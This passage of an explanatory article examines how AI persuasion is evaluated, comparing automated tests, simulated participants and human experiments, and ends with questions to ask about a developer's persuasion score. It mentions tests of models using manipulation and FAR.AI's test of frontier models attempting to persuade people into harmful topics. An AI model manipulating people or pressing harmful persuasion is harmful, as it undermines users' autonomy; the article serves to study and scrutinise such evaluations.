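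General capability explains some of the agreement that remains. Subjective Opinion's ranking of the models was closer to the capability benchmarks' ranking than to that of any other persuasion test. Its correlation with Reduce Meat fell from 0.56 to about zero once the researchers controlled for capability. Across all eight tests, controlling for capability lowered the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.15. This doesn't invalidate the tests, because more capable models may really be more persuasive. But a developer who already knows that a model is more capable learns little from a persuasion score that rises with capability.

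The five tests without manipulation agreed fairly well with one another (0.56), while the three with manipulation hardly agreed at all (0.03). The researchers tried 18 ways of grouping the tests, and this difference was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for that. They had also changed the original tests to fit a shared setup, for instance by replacing the simulated targets, so their results apply to the adapted versions.

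### Simulated people who are too easy to persuade

The nine-test comparison can't show which tests predict human persuasion, because no people took part. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) put real and simulated participants through the same study. They recruited about 1,200 American adults, created a simulated copy of each based on their traits, and added 1,200 invented characters. Participants in all three groups either read a text encouraging greener behaviour or had a five-round chat with an AI that encouraged it.

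The table shows how much average answers changed, converted to a scale with a maximum of 100.

| Outcome | Real people | Simulated copies | Invented characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policies | +1.4 | +5.0 | +10.1 |
| Intention to act | +0.7 | +10.7 | +18.7 |
| Sustainable consumption | +1.7 | +13.9 | +24.6 |
| Reported behaviour, based on plastic use | +0.1 | −20.9 | −16.6 |

The last row measures how much plastic people had already used, which a short chat can't change. Real people's answers stayed the same, but the simulated participants' answers changed substantially, perhaps because the models playing them gave whatever answer seemed socially desirable. Basing the simulated participants on real people reduced the exaggeration for the first three outcomes but did not remove it.

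Exaggerated effects would matter less if simulations still showed which chatbot is most persuasive. Suppose three chatbots shift simulated residents' views on the traffic charge by 20, 15 and 10 points. If they shift real residents' views by 6, 4 and 2 points, the ranking is the same, and a developer can use the simulation to choose which chatbot to test on people. But if the real effects are 2, 6 and 4 points, a developer who relies on the simulation will choose the least persuasive chatbot.

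The environmental study gives little evidence that simulated participants can predict which strategies will persuade real people. Doudkin and colleagues first tried seven persuasive strategies on 15,000 simulated participants and kept the four that did best. Almost none of the four had a detectable effect on real people. For reported behaviour, the correlation between the strategies' effects on simulated participants and on real people was −0.97, meaning that strategies that did better on one group tended to do worse on the other. But that figure comes from only four strategies, and real people changed so little that the strategies could hardly be ranked. A fairer test would use strategies that are known to differ in their effects on real people.

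### The case for automated tests

Developers can run automated tests far more often than human experiments. Dementaviciute and colleagues planned 2,480 scored attempts for each model, or about 37,000 in all. A developer could repeat them on every new version of a model, with the same questions and the same target, as long as the target model remains available. Human experiments are harder to repeat under the same conditions, because participants remember earlier studies and the news changes their opinions.

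Automated tests can cover subjects that would be unethical to test on people, as FAR.AI argues for its Attempt-to-Persuade test in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*. That test counts attempts instead of successes, so it avoids much of the criticism of using simulated people, though the simulated target's replies can still affect the result.

Some automated judges match human judgements well. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with people 77% of the time about which of two written justifications was more persuasive, across 211 pairs. An earlier review they cite found strong agreement for tests that score arguments and mixed agreement for tests that measure changes in belief or behaviour. But people who compare two texts are also judging how persuasive they seem, so agreement with the model shows that it can stand in for a panel of raters. It doesn't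 show whether either can predict who will change their mind.

Human experiments also disagree with each other. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, GPT-5 ranked first or last depending on its instructions. Persuasiveness may depend so much on the task that no single score could capture it, even in experiments with people. This is a fair response to the complaint that automated tests disagree, but it gives no reason to trust a test that has never been compared with results from people.

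Some machine learning teams work with social scientists. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who ran the experiments on conspiracy beliefs, co-wrote FAR.AI's update with Kowal and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute also runs large experiments with human participants, and it cautions in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that people may not choose to have such long conversations outside a study.

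A sensible approach is to screen many models and instructions with automated tests, then test a few of them on people. Those few should include some with low scores, because a developer that tests only the high scorers will never find out whether the automated test misses persuasive models.

### Questions to ask about a persuasion score

- Who or what was the target? If it was a model, the developer should name it and show how its responses compare with people's.
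- Did anyone change their mind or behaviour, or did raters only judge the text?
- What was the comparison, and if it was with people, who were they?
- What did the developer tell the model to do, and how many versions of the instructions did it try?
- How often did the model refuse, openly or by arguing the other side, and did those refusals count as failures?
- Had the tested version already had its safety training? A score from the finished product combines ability with willingness.
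- Does the score add anything to what general capability benchmarks already show?
- How precise is it? xAI doesn't report how many games lie behind Grok 4.20's 8% win rate. If there were 50, the model won four, and the plausible range runs from about 3% to 19%, which includes Grok 4's 13%.
- What score would have made the company delay the release or add protections? If it didn't decide beforehand, it can describe almost any result as acceptable.
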